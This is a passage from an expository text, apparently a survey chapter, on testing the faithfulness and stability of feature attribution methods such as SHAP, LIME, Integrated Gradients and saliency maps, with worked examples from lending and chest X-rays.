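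Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, proved that this problem affects a large class of methods and models. Their theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of its features, $f(x)=\sum_j f_j(x_j)$, each feature gets the score that its own function would get alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. For a model of this additive form, it follows that

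$$\phi_j=f_j(x_j)-\mathbb E\bigl[f_j(X_j)\bigr],$$

where $X_j$ is a value of the feature drawn from the baseline.

The shape of $f_j$ near $x_j$ barely constrains this number. We can make the function rise, fall or stay flat there, then adjust it far away until the average, and therefore the score, takes any value we like. This requires a baseline that includes values outside the neighbourhood of $x_j$. The theorem also assumes that the class of models is flexible enough to represent piecewise linear functions. This is true of neural networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones on unchanged.

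Bilodeau and colleagues state the result in terms of hypothesis tests. A user wants to know whether the output stays constant when feature $j$ moves by at most $\delta$ from its current value. The null hypothesis is that it does, and the alternative is that it varies substantially. A test is any rule that turns the scores into a probability of rejecting the null hypothesis. Its specificity is the probability of not rejecting a true null hypothesis, and its sensitivity is the probability of rejecting a false one. Both are guarantees, so the least favourable model in the class determines them. A user who ignores the scores and rejects at random 30% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.3 and a specificity of 0.7. The theorem is that every test based only on the scores satisfies

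$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity},$$

which means that no such test can guarantee more than random rejection does.

The last step of the proof compares a flat model and a varying model that have the same scores. The test uses only the scores, so it rejects with the same probability $p$ in both cases. Its sensitivity is at most $p$ and its specificity at most $1-p$. The same argument applies to a rising model and a falling one, so an applicant can't reliably infer from the scores whether to raise or lower a feature.

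Comparing several methods may not help much either. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows that methods satisfying the standard axioms tend to produce similar scores. Agreement between SHAP and Integrated Gradients may therefore reflect their shared axioms, so it isn't independent evidence that either method describes how the model behaves near the input.

Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments to see whether their theorem about all possible models matters for the ones people train. They repeatedly trained neural networks to high accuracy on real data and compared the scores from SHAP and Integrated Gradients with how the networks behaved. One task was to say whether the output rose or fell with a feature, illustrated with data on wine quality. The other was to say whether the output varied with the feature at all, illustrated with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs.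 The pairs of sensitivity and specificity lay near the line for random guessing, so the scores were about as accurate as guessing for these trained networks.

### Why one set of scores can't always give good advice

In *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2023) found a limit that applies to any method that returns one number per feature, even one with perfect knowledge of the model. Switching to a method that isn't complete or isn't linear therefore doesn't avoid it. The limit concerns recourse, which is a person's ability to get a better result by changing their own features.

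Fokkema and colleagues call a method recourse sensitive if its scores point towards a helpful change whenever the person can make one within some distance $\delta$. A method is robust if small changes in the input never make the scores jump, so that similar applicants get similar advice. They prove that, for any reasonable way of measuring what the person wants, there is a continuous model for which no method has both properties.

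The model can be as simple as $f(x)=x^2$. Suppose a person wants to raise the output by at least 0.5 and can move $x$ by at most 1, and the sign of the score shows which way to move. Moving right works from any $x\ge-0.25$, and moving left works from any $x\le0.25$. Below $-0.25$ only moving left works, so the score must be negative, and above 0.25 only moving right works, so it must be positive. If the score changes continuously, it must be zero somewhere in between. A score of zero means no change, even though a person at that point could succeed by moving in either direction.

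Fokkema and colleagues give an example based on one author's attempts to get a photograph accepted for a Dutch railway card. Their model rejects a photograph if the person and the background are too similar in brightness. For one rejected picture, the gradient methods gave every pixel a score of zero, SHAP gave every pixel a tiny negative score, and LIME, when told which pixels belonged to the person, gave every pixel the same large positive score. Changing the pixels according to any of these scores would have left the contrast the same, but darkening the background would have got the picture accepted.

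This limit is less damaging than the one Bilodeau and colleagues found, because a method can still give good advice if we let the advice change abruptly between similar inputs. A counterfactual explanation always offers recourse where it exists, though two nearly identical applicants may receive opposite recommendations. Fokkema and colleagues think recourse should take priority over robustness, which seems right because both applicants would get advice that works. They also suggest reporting every direction that helps instead of just one. Using models for which the nearest acceptable input is always unique, such as linear classifiers, also avoids the conflict between recourse and robustness, but adding a single squared feature can bring it back.

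### Inputs that never occur

Scores can also mislead when a method runs the model on unrealistic inputs. Interventional SHAP fills in absent features without regard to the ones it keeps, so it might combine an age of 22 with thirty years of credit history. The training data contains no such person, so training did little to determine what the model outputs for that combination.

Suppose a lender records income twice, from the tax return ($x_1$) and from the employer ($x_2$), and the two always agree. Each is 0 for a low income or 1 for a high one, and half of applicants have a high income. The models $x_1$ and $11x_1-10x_2$ then make the same prediction for every real applicant. For a high earner, the interventional Shapley values are 0.5 and 0 for the first model, but 5.5 and $-5$ for the second. The second model's large scores come from imaginary applicants whose two income figures disagree.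 *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites researchers in risk management who objected to interventional values because highly correlated features can get implausibly large scores.

People who read the explanations may not notice that they rely on impossible combinations of feature values. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), an audit of Shapley methods for high-stakes settings, the variant that analysts rated clearest creates even more of these combinations because it draws every absent feature separately.

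Some newer methods use only realistic replacements. *RelShap* (2026) describes one that trains a second model to recognise inputs resembling the data and discards the rest, and notes that the explanations may then depend on how good the second model is. Realistic replacements don't solve the problem that Bilodeau and colleagues identified, however, because a feature's score can have the wrong sign even when the model has only one feature and impossible combinations can't occur.

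### Does the worst case matter?

Defenders of feature scores can reply that the theorem concerns the worst case, since a single model that violates a guarantee is enough to break it, and people don't train models to make SHAP fail. The experiments with trained networks are one answer to this objection.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) make the reply more precise in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* They consider all the models that make the observed prediction and fit what the user already knows, such as that the model is a decision tree. An explanation is informative if it narrows down how these models could behave on other inputs. SHAP scores are informative if the model is known to be a decision tree with a small maximum depth, but not if it could be any decision tree. Gradients are informative for functions whose slope and curvature are small enough, but not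 for differentiable functions in general.

In the one-feature example, a score of 0.5 means the slope averages 0.5 between 0 and 1. If we also know that the slope changes by at most $K$ per unit of $x$, then the slope at 1 can't be lower than $0.5-K/2$. If $K$ is below 1, the model's output must be rising at 1, so the usual reading of the score is correct. For $1.5x-x^2$, $K$ is 2, and the slope at 1 is $-0.5$, the lowest value the bound allows. So a score combined with a bound on curvature can answer the applicant's question, but SHAP doesn't supply the bound. Smoothness without a bound isn't enough, and *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) cites work showing that SHAP scores can mislead even for infinitely differentiable models.

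The theorem also doesn't apply to models known to be linear, or to questions about infinitesimal changes, whose effect the gradient measures by definition. But few applicants need to know about changes that small. Many credit models are collections of decision trees, whose output changes in steps, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere even if an extra £500 of income would change the decision.

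Recent experiments suggest that scores can carry some information about the direction of a feature's effect, but that direction and importance are different properties. *$\phi$-Table* (2025) reports that, in tests on a synthetic function with known feature roles, many of the features with the largest SHAP values had no clear positive or negative effect. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP scores for patterns of activity inside a language model with the measured effect of deleting those patterns. Scores for the individual case predicted the direction of effects better, while in one part of the network scores averaged over many cases ranked the patterns' importance better. The study covers one model, one layer and one task.

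*Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?*, a practitioner's essay, describes rejecting these methods because nobody has perfectly defined what they measure as "explainability perfectionism". It treats such criticisms mostly as guidance for research. This is a fair defence of an engineer who uses scores to decide what to investigate next, since a misleading score wastes one experiment. But a refused applicant can't test the score, and may spend a year paying down a debt that made no difference to the decision.

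### Running the model on the changed input

Whoever has access to the model can avoid the inference altogether by changing the input and looking at the output. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this works for models whose output changes by at most $L$ per unit of the feature. To find out whether the output varies by some amount $\varepsilon$ within a distance $\delta$, the user runs the model on $n$ random values in that range and concludes that the feature matters if the output ever differs. If the feature has no effect, the output never differs, so the specificity is 1. If it has an effect, the output can't change and change back within a very narrow interval, so every query has a reasonable chance of revealing it. The sensitivity is

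$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n.$$

If the fraction is 0.1, 44 evaluations of the model give a sensitivity of 99%, so testing each of ten features would take 440 evaluations. Exact Shapley values for ten features require the model's output for 1,024 sets of features, which takes 20,480 evaluations with only twenty background cases.

Cheon and colleagues apply the same idea to loans. Their responsiveness score for a feature is the share of possible changes to that feature that would turn a refusal into an approval. In their example, the model refuses a 24-year-old with three loans and no guarantor. It would approve the same person with two loans or none, but not with one, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Adding a guarantor always leads to approval, so that feature scores 1. Age scores 0 because the applicant can't change it. The method considers only changes that could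 happen and adjusts other features where necessary, so an applicant whose credit history gets longer also gets older. This avoids some of the impossible inputs that SHAP creates.

Cheon and colleagues then checked how often standard explanations listed a feature that could reverse the decision by itself. They trained a logistic regression on data about 5,842 borrowers and listed the four top-scoring features for everyone it refused. In 77.3% of SHAP explanations and 92.7% of LIME explanations, none of the listed features could have reversed the refusal by itself. This is partly because 36.8% of the refused applicants would have had to change several features at once, and 22.2% could not have got approval by any possible change. Changing a single feature would have been enough for the remaining 41%. SHAP listed such a feature for just over half of them, and LIME for fewer than a fifth.

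Logistic regression is linear apart from a final step that turns its output into a probability, so the impossibility theorem can't explain these failures. SHAP measures how a feature moved the prediction away from the average. It doesn't account for whether the applicant can change the feature, or whether any feasible change would reverse the decision.

With more complex models, it can also be unclear which direction a feature needs to change. In a second dataset, a model made of many decision trees refused an applicant with a monthly income of 4,100 and would have approved them only if their income fell by at least 581. Another applicant was using 99% of their available credit. The model would have approved them at 66%, refused them at 55%, and approved them again at anything below about 50%. A letter that listed "income" or "credit utilisation" as a reason would have led both applicants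 to make changes that didn't help.

Unlike a Shapley value, a responsiveness score has an obvious interpretation and a margin of error. If none of 500 randomly chosen changes to a feature reverses the decision, Cheon and colleagues can say with 99% confidence that at most about 1% of the possible changes would. The score still depends on which changes are counted as possible. Cheon and colleagues exclude only those that are plainly impossible, so their scores are upper bounds, and an applicant may be unable to make some of the changes counted. Scores for single features also can't help people who need to change several at once, although the method can be used to identify and warn them.

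Even correct answers can go out of date. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025) point out in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* that when many applicants follow the same advice, the population changes, and a lender who retrains the model on the new data may move the threshold they were trying to reach.

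## How can faithfulness be tested when nobody knows the right explanation?

A lender can check whether income matters to a credit model by changing the income and running the model again. A heatmap of a chest X-ray is harder to check because it assigns importance to thousands of pixels at once. Nobody has the correct heatmap to compare it with, so researchers have had to find indirect tests.

### Comparing heatmaps with radiologists' outlines

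One substitute for the right explanation is an expert's opinion. For example, radiologists outline the abnormality on each X-ray, and the tester measures how well the region highlighted by the explanation matches the outline. A common score is the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover together. If each region covers 100 pixels and they share 50, the score is 50/150, or one third.

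In 2022, Adriel Saporta and colleagues compared seven widely used heatmap methods with radiologists on ten conditions, including lung lesions and fluid around the lungs. The heatmaps located the abnormalities less accurately than the radiologists did. Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* presented the study as a warning against relying on heatmaps in the clinic.

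That is a good reason not to use heatmaps to show doctors where a lesion is, but it doesn't prove that the heatmaps were unfaithful. The outline records where the disease is, and the heatmap is supposed to record what the model used. If a model recognises pneumonia from a hospital's mark in the corner of the film, a faithful heatmap will highlight the mark and score zero. Grad-CAM's coarse heatmaps will also score badly on small lesions, even if the model relies only on those lesions. But an enlarged heart is in roughly the same place on every X-ray, so software that always highlighted the middle of the chest would score well without using the model.

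Agreement with experts therefore measures plausibility at least as much as faithfulness. It is evidence of faithfulness only if the tester already knows that the model relies on the region the experts outlined.

### Comparing trained networks with random ones

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests that don't require an expert. Both assume that a heatmap can't explain what a network has learned if it looks the same when the network has learned something else or nothing.

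One test replaces a trained network's parameters with random values, starting at the layer nearest the output and working down until no learned parameters remain, and compares the heatmaps along the way. The other shuffles the labels of the training images, trains a new network until it has memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels, and compares its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

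Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed because their heatmaps changed substantially as the parameters became random. Guided Backpropagation is a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network, which makes its pictures cleaner. It failed because its heatmaps barely changed. They also resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in a picture without any trained model.

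Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. A bird was still recognisable in its heatmap after many layers had been randomised, but the ranking of pixels by signed score was unrelated to the original ranking. The method multiplies by each pixel's difference from the baseline when calculating its score, so the heatmap partly reproduces the input image. For a white digit on a black background, with a black baseline, every background pixel scores zero whatever the network computes.

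Many researchers adopted these tests, and others soon disputed them. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argued that the choice of images was to blame for the results. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing else, so the correct heatmap for a trained network should highlight the digit, and the heatmap for a random network may well do the same. They made pictures containing a digit and a shape, then trained one network to name the digit and another to identify the shape. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object for each network, and both heatmaps looked different from the random network's. It also succeeded on pairs of photographs, such as an espresso next to a baboon, where only the espresso determined the label.

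In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) criticised the scoring. A method scores well if its heatmaps before and after randomisation are dissimilar. They proved that uncorrelated noise achieves very low similarity on the usual measure, so a method that returned random dots would pass. This helps explain why plain gradients, whose heatmaps are noisy, scored well.

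Binder and colleagues also pointed out that randomising only the upper layers shouldn't change a faithful heatmap completely. If the lower layers don't respond to a smooth stretch of water, no upper layer can use it, whether trained or random, so the water should stay dark in the heatmap before and after randomisation. They also tested the methods by covering parts of the image and measuring the effect on the output. Guided Backpropagation did much better than plain gradients and Integrated Gradients, the reverse of the ranking from the randomisation test.

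*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) describes two new versions of the test. One uses repeated sampling to reduce the influence of noise. The other randomises the whole network and measures how much more complex the explanation becomes, which avoids the biased similarity measures.

The dispute undermines the use of randomisation tests to rank methods, or to reject a method everywhere because it failed on pictures of single objects. The tests are still useful for checking individual heatmaps. If a random network produces nearly the same heatmap for a particular X-ray as the trained network does, that heatmap is no evidence of what the trained network has learned, even if it happens to highlight the right place. A hospital can run this check on its own model and images, but passing it means little, since a heatmap of random dots would also pass.

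### Testing an explanation against a null model

The same idea can become a proper hypothesis test if the random networks serve as null models, which are systems known to lack the mechanism the analyst is looking for. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows why such a test is needed, using Google's language model BERT. The researchers randomized all of BERT's parameters, ran it on 300 sentences from film reviews, and looked for patterns of activity that correlated with whether the review was positive. Several correlations reached $p<0.05$.

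They had deliberately tested many patterns without correcting for the number of tests, which is a beginner's mistake. Someone who runs 600 tests at the 5% level should expect about 30 to succeed by chance, and a standard correction would remove such results.

They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a network's internal activity as its input, to predict sentiment from the random network, and it did better than chance. The probe could do this because random layers scramble the words of a review without erasing them, so the activity still differs between reviews that contain "awful" and reviews that don't. The probe learned to predict sentiment from these differences, even though the network itself had learned nothing about sentiment.

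The relevant comparison is therefore with random networks, not with guessing. The analyst chooses a measure $T$ of how well an explanation fits, such as the probe's accuracy. For a heatmap, $T$ could be the correlation between the pixels' scores and the measured effects of changing those pixels. The analyst computes $T$ for the trained network and for $B$ random ones, using the same method each time, and then calculates

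$$p=\frac{1+\#\{b: T_b\ge T_{\text{trained}}\}}{B+1}.$$

If training made no difference to $T$, the trained network would be equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all $B+1$ networks, so it would rank first with probability $1/(B+1)$. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible $p$ is $1/21\approx0.048$, just below the conventional threshold. If one random network does as well as the trained one, $p$ rises to $2/21\approx0.095$. Using more random networks makes the test more sensitive, but the false-alarm rate stays at or below the chosen threshold however many are used.

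The researchers repeated the sentiment experiment with 1,000 sentences and 100 random networks. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random networks. In a similar experiment on parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers significantly outperformed those on the random networks.

They also tried to predict the latitude and longitude of places from a small language model's processing of their names. The model's initial representations of the names, before any layers had processed them, already accounted for about 45% of the variation. With random layers, this fell to about 38% by the final layer, and the trained model's final layers did clearly better than that. So the trained layers contribute something, but comparing them with guessing would have greatly exaggerated how much.

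A small $p$ shows only that the explanation fits the trained network better than it would fit a random one. An explanation could pass this test and still be wrong about most of what the network does.

### Deleting the features with the highest scores

Deletion tests check an explanation against the model's behaviour. The tester removes the highest-scored pixels or words, a few at a time, and records how fast the output falls. If it falls quickly, the explanation identifies features that matter to the output. Insertion tests work in reverse, starting from a blank image and restoring the highest-scored pixels first.

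As with Shapley values, the tester has to fill the gaps with something, such as black, grey or noise. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) ranked more than 15 explanation methods by deletion for one network, using over 2,000 photographs. The ranking changed considerably depending on what filled the gaps.

Two tests of faithfulness can disagree even for a linear model. Take $f(a,b)=3a+b$ at the input $(1,5)$. Setting $a$ to zero changes the output by 3 and setting $b$ to zero changes it by 5, so $b$ matters more by this test. But adding a random amount between 0 and 1 to a feature changes the output by an average of 1.5 for $a$ and 0.5 for $b$, so $a$ matters more. The first test favours methods that multiply the gradient by the input, and the second favours the plain gradient. Picard and colleagues prove a general version of this result for linear models. Neither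 test is wrong, but the first measures the effect of setting a feature to zero and the second measures the effect of a small change to it.

Deletion also creates unrealistic inputs, as interventional SHAP does. An X-ray with black squares over the lungs might get a lower score for pneumonia because the squares cover the evidence, or because the network's output on such strange images is unpredictable. Picard and colleagues found that the fillings that removed information more effectively also made the images less like the training data. Insertion gave more stable rankings, but 80% of the insertion score came from stages at which the images were very unlike the training data, so a method could score well just by making the image look normal again quickly.

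Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2019 called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". The tester deletes the highest-scored features from every image in the dataset, trains a new network on what is left, and measures how far accuracy falls. The new network has trained on images with gaps, so unfamiliarity with the gaps no longer explains a drop in accuracy.

However, the retrained network is not the one being explained. In the earlier lender example, the income figures from the tax return and the employer always agree. If the model uses only the tax return figure, a faithful explanation gives that figure all the credit. After the tester deletes it and retrains, the new model uses the employer's figure and is just as accurate, so the faithful explanation appears to have picked an unimportant feature. Retraining shows whether the data contain other evidence for the outcome. Deletion without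 retraining tests the original model, but on strange inputs.

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out that some tests for language models can compare explanation methods unfairly because they remove different amounts of information for different methods, for example by deleting words in proportion to their scores. It proposes adjusting the results for the information each method is expected to remove.

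### How far the metrics agree

There are now many numerical measures of faithfulness, and most use some form of deletion. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness are two common measures for explanations that name a few features. Sufficiency is the fall in the model's output when only the named features remain, so a small fall is good. Comprehensiveness is the fall when the tester deletes only the named features, so a large fall is good.

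*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that these two measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. For example, a model might give an applicant a 0.9 probability of repaying. One explanation gives income as the reason, and the other gives the payment record.

| Feature named | Output with only this feature | Output without this feature |
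|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Payment record | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Income scores better on sufficiency, because the output falls by 0.3 when only income is kept and by 0.6 when only the payment record is kept. The payment record scores better on comprehensiveness, because deleting it lowers the output by 0.2, while deleting income lowers it by 0.1. This could happen if the applicant's savings can largely substitute for income but nothing can substitute for the payment record.

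Shanklin and colleagues show that both measures can also conflict with infidelity, which uses the scores to predict how the output will change when the input changes, then averages the squared error of those predictions. They argue that such conflicts arise mostly because the metrics test different claims, not because of measurement error. For example, "Income was the reason" could mean that income was enough for the result or that the result depended on it. On this view, no study will discover the correct metric, and testers have to decide which claim their users will take the explanation to make.

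Experiments have found for years that faithfulness metrics disagree. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Tomsett and colleagues showed in earlier work that several popular metrics correlated only weakly, and that the method one metric ranked highest was often ranked lowest by another. Recent benchmarks are somewhat more encouraging. *DocXEval* (2026), which evaluates explanations for models that process documents, found strong correlations among five faithfulness metrics and moderate correlations, of about 0.5 to 0.65, between a sixth metric and those five. Two more metrics correlated with none of the rest. At least three of the five that agreed work by removing or replacing features, so some of their agreement may come from this shared procedure, and they may all have its faults.

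*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) turns each explanation method's scores into a predictor and measures how well that predictor matches the model on new cases. The researchers ranked four explanation methods this way in each of 1,040 settings. Their rankings had an average correlation of 0.45 with those from faithfulness correlation, an established metric. With four methods, a correlation of 0.4 can mean that the third-best method on one metric comes first on the other, while the remaining three keep their order. A hospital could therefore easily choose a different method depending on which metric it used.

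*Local Additive Feature Attribution* sensibly recommends using several metrics and reporting where they disagree. Averaging them into a single score would hide the difference between features that are enough for a prediction and features that are necessary for it, which may be what a doctor or an applicant needs to know.

### Planting the right answer

Researchers can also build a model that relies on a feature they chose, so that they know the right explanation in advance. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues did this with X-rays of hands and knees and with photographs of dogs in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). In one experiment, they trained a model to estimate age from hand X-rays and added a hospital tag to every training image of a child who had not reached puberty. They trained other models on images with stripes or a blurred background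 as the shortcut.

They then checked that the model had learned the shortcut by adding the tag to images the model had placed in other classes. If more than 85% switched to the class associated with the tag, they counted the model as relying on the tag. Normal models switched less than 10% of the time.

If a model relies on the tag, the correct heatmap should highlight the tag. The table gives the average similarity between such a heatmap and those that four methods produced for tagged X-rays of hands. Adebayo and colleagues treat a similarity of 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over noisy copies of the image.

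| Method | Model that relies on the tag | Normal model |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 |

All four methods highlighted the tag when the model relied on it, but they also highlighted it considerably when the model ignored it. For the dog photographs, the plain gradient even matched the tag better for the normal model (0.76) than for the one with the shortcut (0.71). Guided Backpropagation was best at finding the tag but also produced the most false alarms, which is unsurprising because it resembles an edge detector. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

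These figures are based on the assumption that a model with the shortcut uses nothing else. The check shows that adding the tag is usually enough to change the prediction, but the model may still use the bones, and a faithful heatmap would then highlight them too. This could explain some of the imperfect scores in the first column, but not the false alarms in the second.

An engineer looking for a shortcut usually doesn't know what it is, and may have only ordinary images to examine. Adebayo and colleagues compared the heatmaps that normal models and models with the shortcut produced for untagged images, and concluded that the methods would not alert anyone to the shortcut. The evidence for this is less clear than for the false alarms, because the heatmaps did differ. Their similarity was only 0.32 to 0.42 for every method except Guided Backpropagation. But an engineer with one model has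 no normal version to compare it with, and wouldn't know what the difference meant.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues in reply that some post hoc explanations may be able to detect unknown shortcuts. The same difficulty affects this argument, because explanations could contain the necessary information without anyone being able to recognise it.

Adebayo and colleagues tested this with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, and only some were warned that it might rely on a shortcut. Among those who weren't warned, the median rating for models with a shortcut was 4 for people who saw only predictions and 3 for people who saw explanations, whichever of the three kinds they saw. So the explanations made people somewhat more cautious, but not enough to reject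 the model.

With the warning, only TCAV brought the median down to 2. SmoothGrad heatmaps left it at 3, even though participants knew what to look for. TCAV measures how much a prediction depends on a concept that the user defines with example images, so it can test for a hospital tag only if someone thinks to supply pictures of hospital tags.

Someone who already suspects that a model relies on hospital tags can test this without an explanation method, by pasting the tag onto ordinary images and counting how many predictions change. Adebayo and colleagues used this test to verify their own models, and it gives a clearer answer than the heatmaps did. Explanations would be most valuable for finding shortcuts that nobody has thought of, but in this study they helped least with those.

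## Does the same analysis give the same explanation twice?

Most of the tests described so far judge a single explanation, and their results mean little if a second run would have produced a different one. Hwang, Lee and colleagues give an example from lending in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026). A model refused a loan with high confidence to an applicant they call Alice, and SHAP's top three reasons were the amount she wanted, her existing credit lines and the length of the loan. When they ran SHAP again on the same model and application, the top three were her savings, checking account and credit history.

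Repeating an analysis can give a different explanation if the method uses random draws. The explanation can also change when someone uses a different baseline or method, alters the input slightly, or retrains the model. Some of this variation is error, but some is correct because the question or the model has changed.

### Random sampling

LIME makes its altered copies of a case at random. *Green LIME* (2025) points out that each run therefore fits the formula to different data, unless the user fixes the seed that determines the computer's random draws. SHAP samples sets of features because even twenty features form more than a million sets. It usually fills in the features missing from a set with values from a small sample of other people, called the background.

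Suppose the true scores for an applicant are 0.22 for income and 0.18 for debt. The method estimates each score by averaging 100 independent draws with a standard deviation of 0.4, so each estimate has a standard error of $0.4/\sqrt{100}=0.04$. The difference between the two estimates has a standard error of about 0.057, which is larger than the true gap of 0.04. The probability that debt comes out ahead of income is

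$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{0.04}{0.4\sqrt{2/100}}\right)\approx 0.24,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Almost one run in four would put the reasons in the wrong order. With 2,500 draws per score, this would happen about once in 5,000 runs.

Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, give a formula for how many draws each score needs before an observed gap counts as significant at the 5% level:

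$$n=\left(\frac{1.96}{\text{gap}}\right)^2(\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2).$$

A gap of 0.04 needs about 770 draws, and a gap of 0.01 needs sixteen times as many. Ordinary SHAP rankings don't always pass such a test. In German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 loan applicants, the top-ranked feature couldn't be confirmed as the most important at the 5% level for more than a quarter of the applicants examined.

LIME's explanations usually vary more than SHAP's when the same analysis is repeated. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, explained income predictions for 120 people several times each and found LIME 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than SHAP. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, ran both methods 50 times on each of 50 cases from four datasets. SHAP gave practically identical scores every time on two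 of the datasets.

Alice's two explanations seem to conflict with that, probably because Hwang and colleagues drew a new background of 100 people for each run. We should expect identical scores only if the background stays the same. A developer who tests SHAP with one fixed background could easily overestimate its reliability.

### Baselines and small changes to the input

Integrated Gradients involves no random draws once the user has chosen a baseline, but the choice of baseline matters a lot. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports how Integrated Gradients scored on 500 photographs with three common baselines, using a faithfulness metric that combines insertion and deletion. The score was 0.156 with an image of zeros, 0.272 with an average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the photograph.

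The effect also depends on the model, so a developer can't assume that a baseline that works well for one network will suit another. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) tests a variant of the method on two networks. Replacing the black baseline with one kind of random noise reduced the overlap between the heatmaps and the objects by three quarters for one network but barely reduced it for the other. Other single-colour baselines mostly gave results similar to black.

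Two explanations that use different baselines can give different numbers and both be correct. Suppose a linear model adds 0.01 to an applicant's score for every £1,000 of income, the applicant earns £30,000 and the average is £40,000. Income then contributes +0.30 against a baseline of zero and −0.10 against the average, because the applicant earns £30,000 more than zero and £10,000 less than the average. Reporting either number without its baseline is a mistake. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposes a ten-item checklist for reporting such assumptions.

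Patel's study also measured how a small change to the input affected SHAP scores. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. Patel kept the model fixed but replaced each person's age with the midpoint of an age band. With only three bands, this moved ages by 6.4 years on average. The predicted class changed for at most 5.8% of people. But for 45% to 94% of people, depending on the bands, the class stayed the same while age's SHAP score changed by a large amount. A change counted as large if it exceeded 95% of the changes produced by rerunning SHAP alone.

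The order of the features hardly changed, and the top three usually stayed the same. So the instability would matter to an analyst comparing the sizes of scores, but much less to an applicant reading a list of reasons. In four of the six conditions, LIME's raw score for age changed by no more than it ordinarily varied between runs. Without that comparison, Patel might have attributed random noise to the age bands.

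Explanations should sometimes change with the input, because the model may treat a 29-year-old and a 35-year-old differently. Fokkema and colleagues also proved that advice can fail to help an applicant if it always changes smoothly with the input.

### When methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used methods such as LIME and SHAP at work. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They mostly counted methods as disagreeing when the top features, their order or their signs differed. One had seen two explanations of the same loan refusal disagree on whether a past bankruptcy counted towards the refusal or against it. Only one of the 25 thought it made sense to compare the raw scores, which are in different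 units.

Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods: LIME, SHAP and four based on gradients. One of their models was a neural network trained on data about 4,937 criminal defendants to reproduce the risk ratings of COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending. The model used only seven features, but 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked them in negatively correlated orders for some defendants. For a classifier of news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top eleven words.

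Agreement was much better in one of the tests on photographs, where LIME and SHAP scored whole regions of each picture and their rankings had a correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad scored individual pixels, and their correlation was 0.001.

Krishna and colleagues used enough samples that adding more barely changed the scores, so random sampling can't explain much of the disagreement. The disagreement mostly supports the argument of Bordt and colleagues that these methods don't all formalise the same idea of importance. More computing would therefore not make the methods agree.

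To find out how people handle conflicting explanations, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of explanations for COMPAS predictions and asked which they would rely on. When SHAP produced one of two conflicting explanations, they chose it two thirds of the time. About a third of their reasons were general beliefs about a method, such as that it was more recent or had better theory behind it. Another third were that one explanation fitted their intuition better. Choosing by intuition is worrying because it favours plausible explanations. If a model has learned something strange, the explanation that reveals it will look wrong and people will reject it.

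Fourteen participants had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven of them used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the disagreement, and two suggested measuring faithfulness. These numbers are small, and it isn't obvious what the other twelve should have done instead, since faithfulness metrics also give conflicting results.

### Retraining and the Rashomon effect

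Developers retrain models when new data arrive, and training often starts from random values. The new model may be just as accurate as the old one but use the features differently. Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. A Rashomon set is the group of models that predict about equally well.

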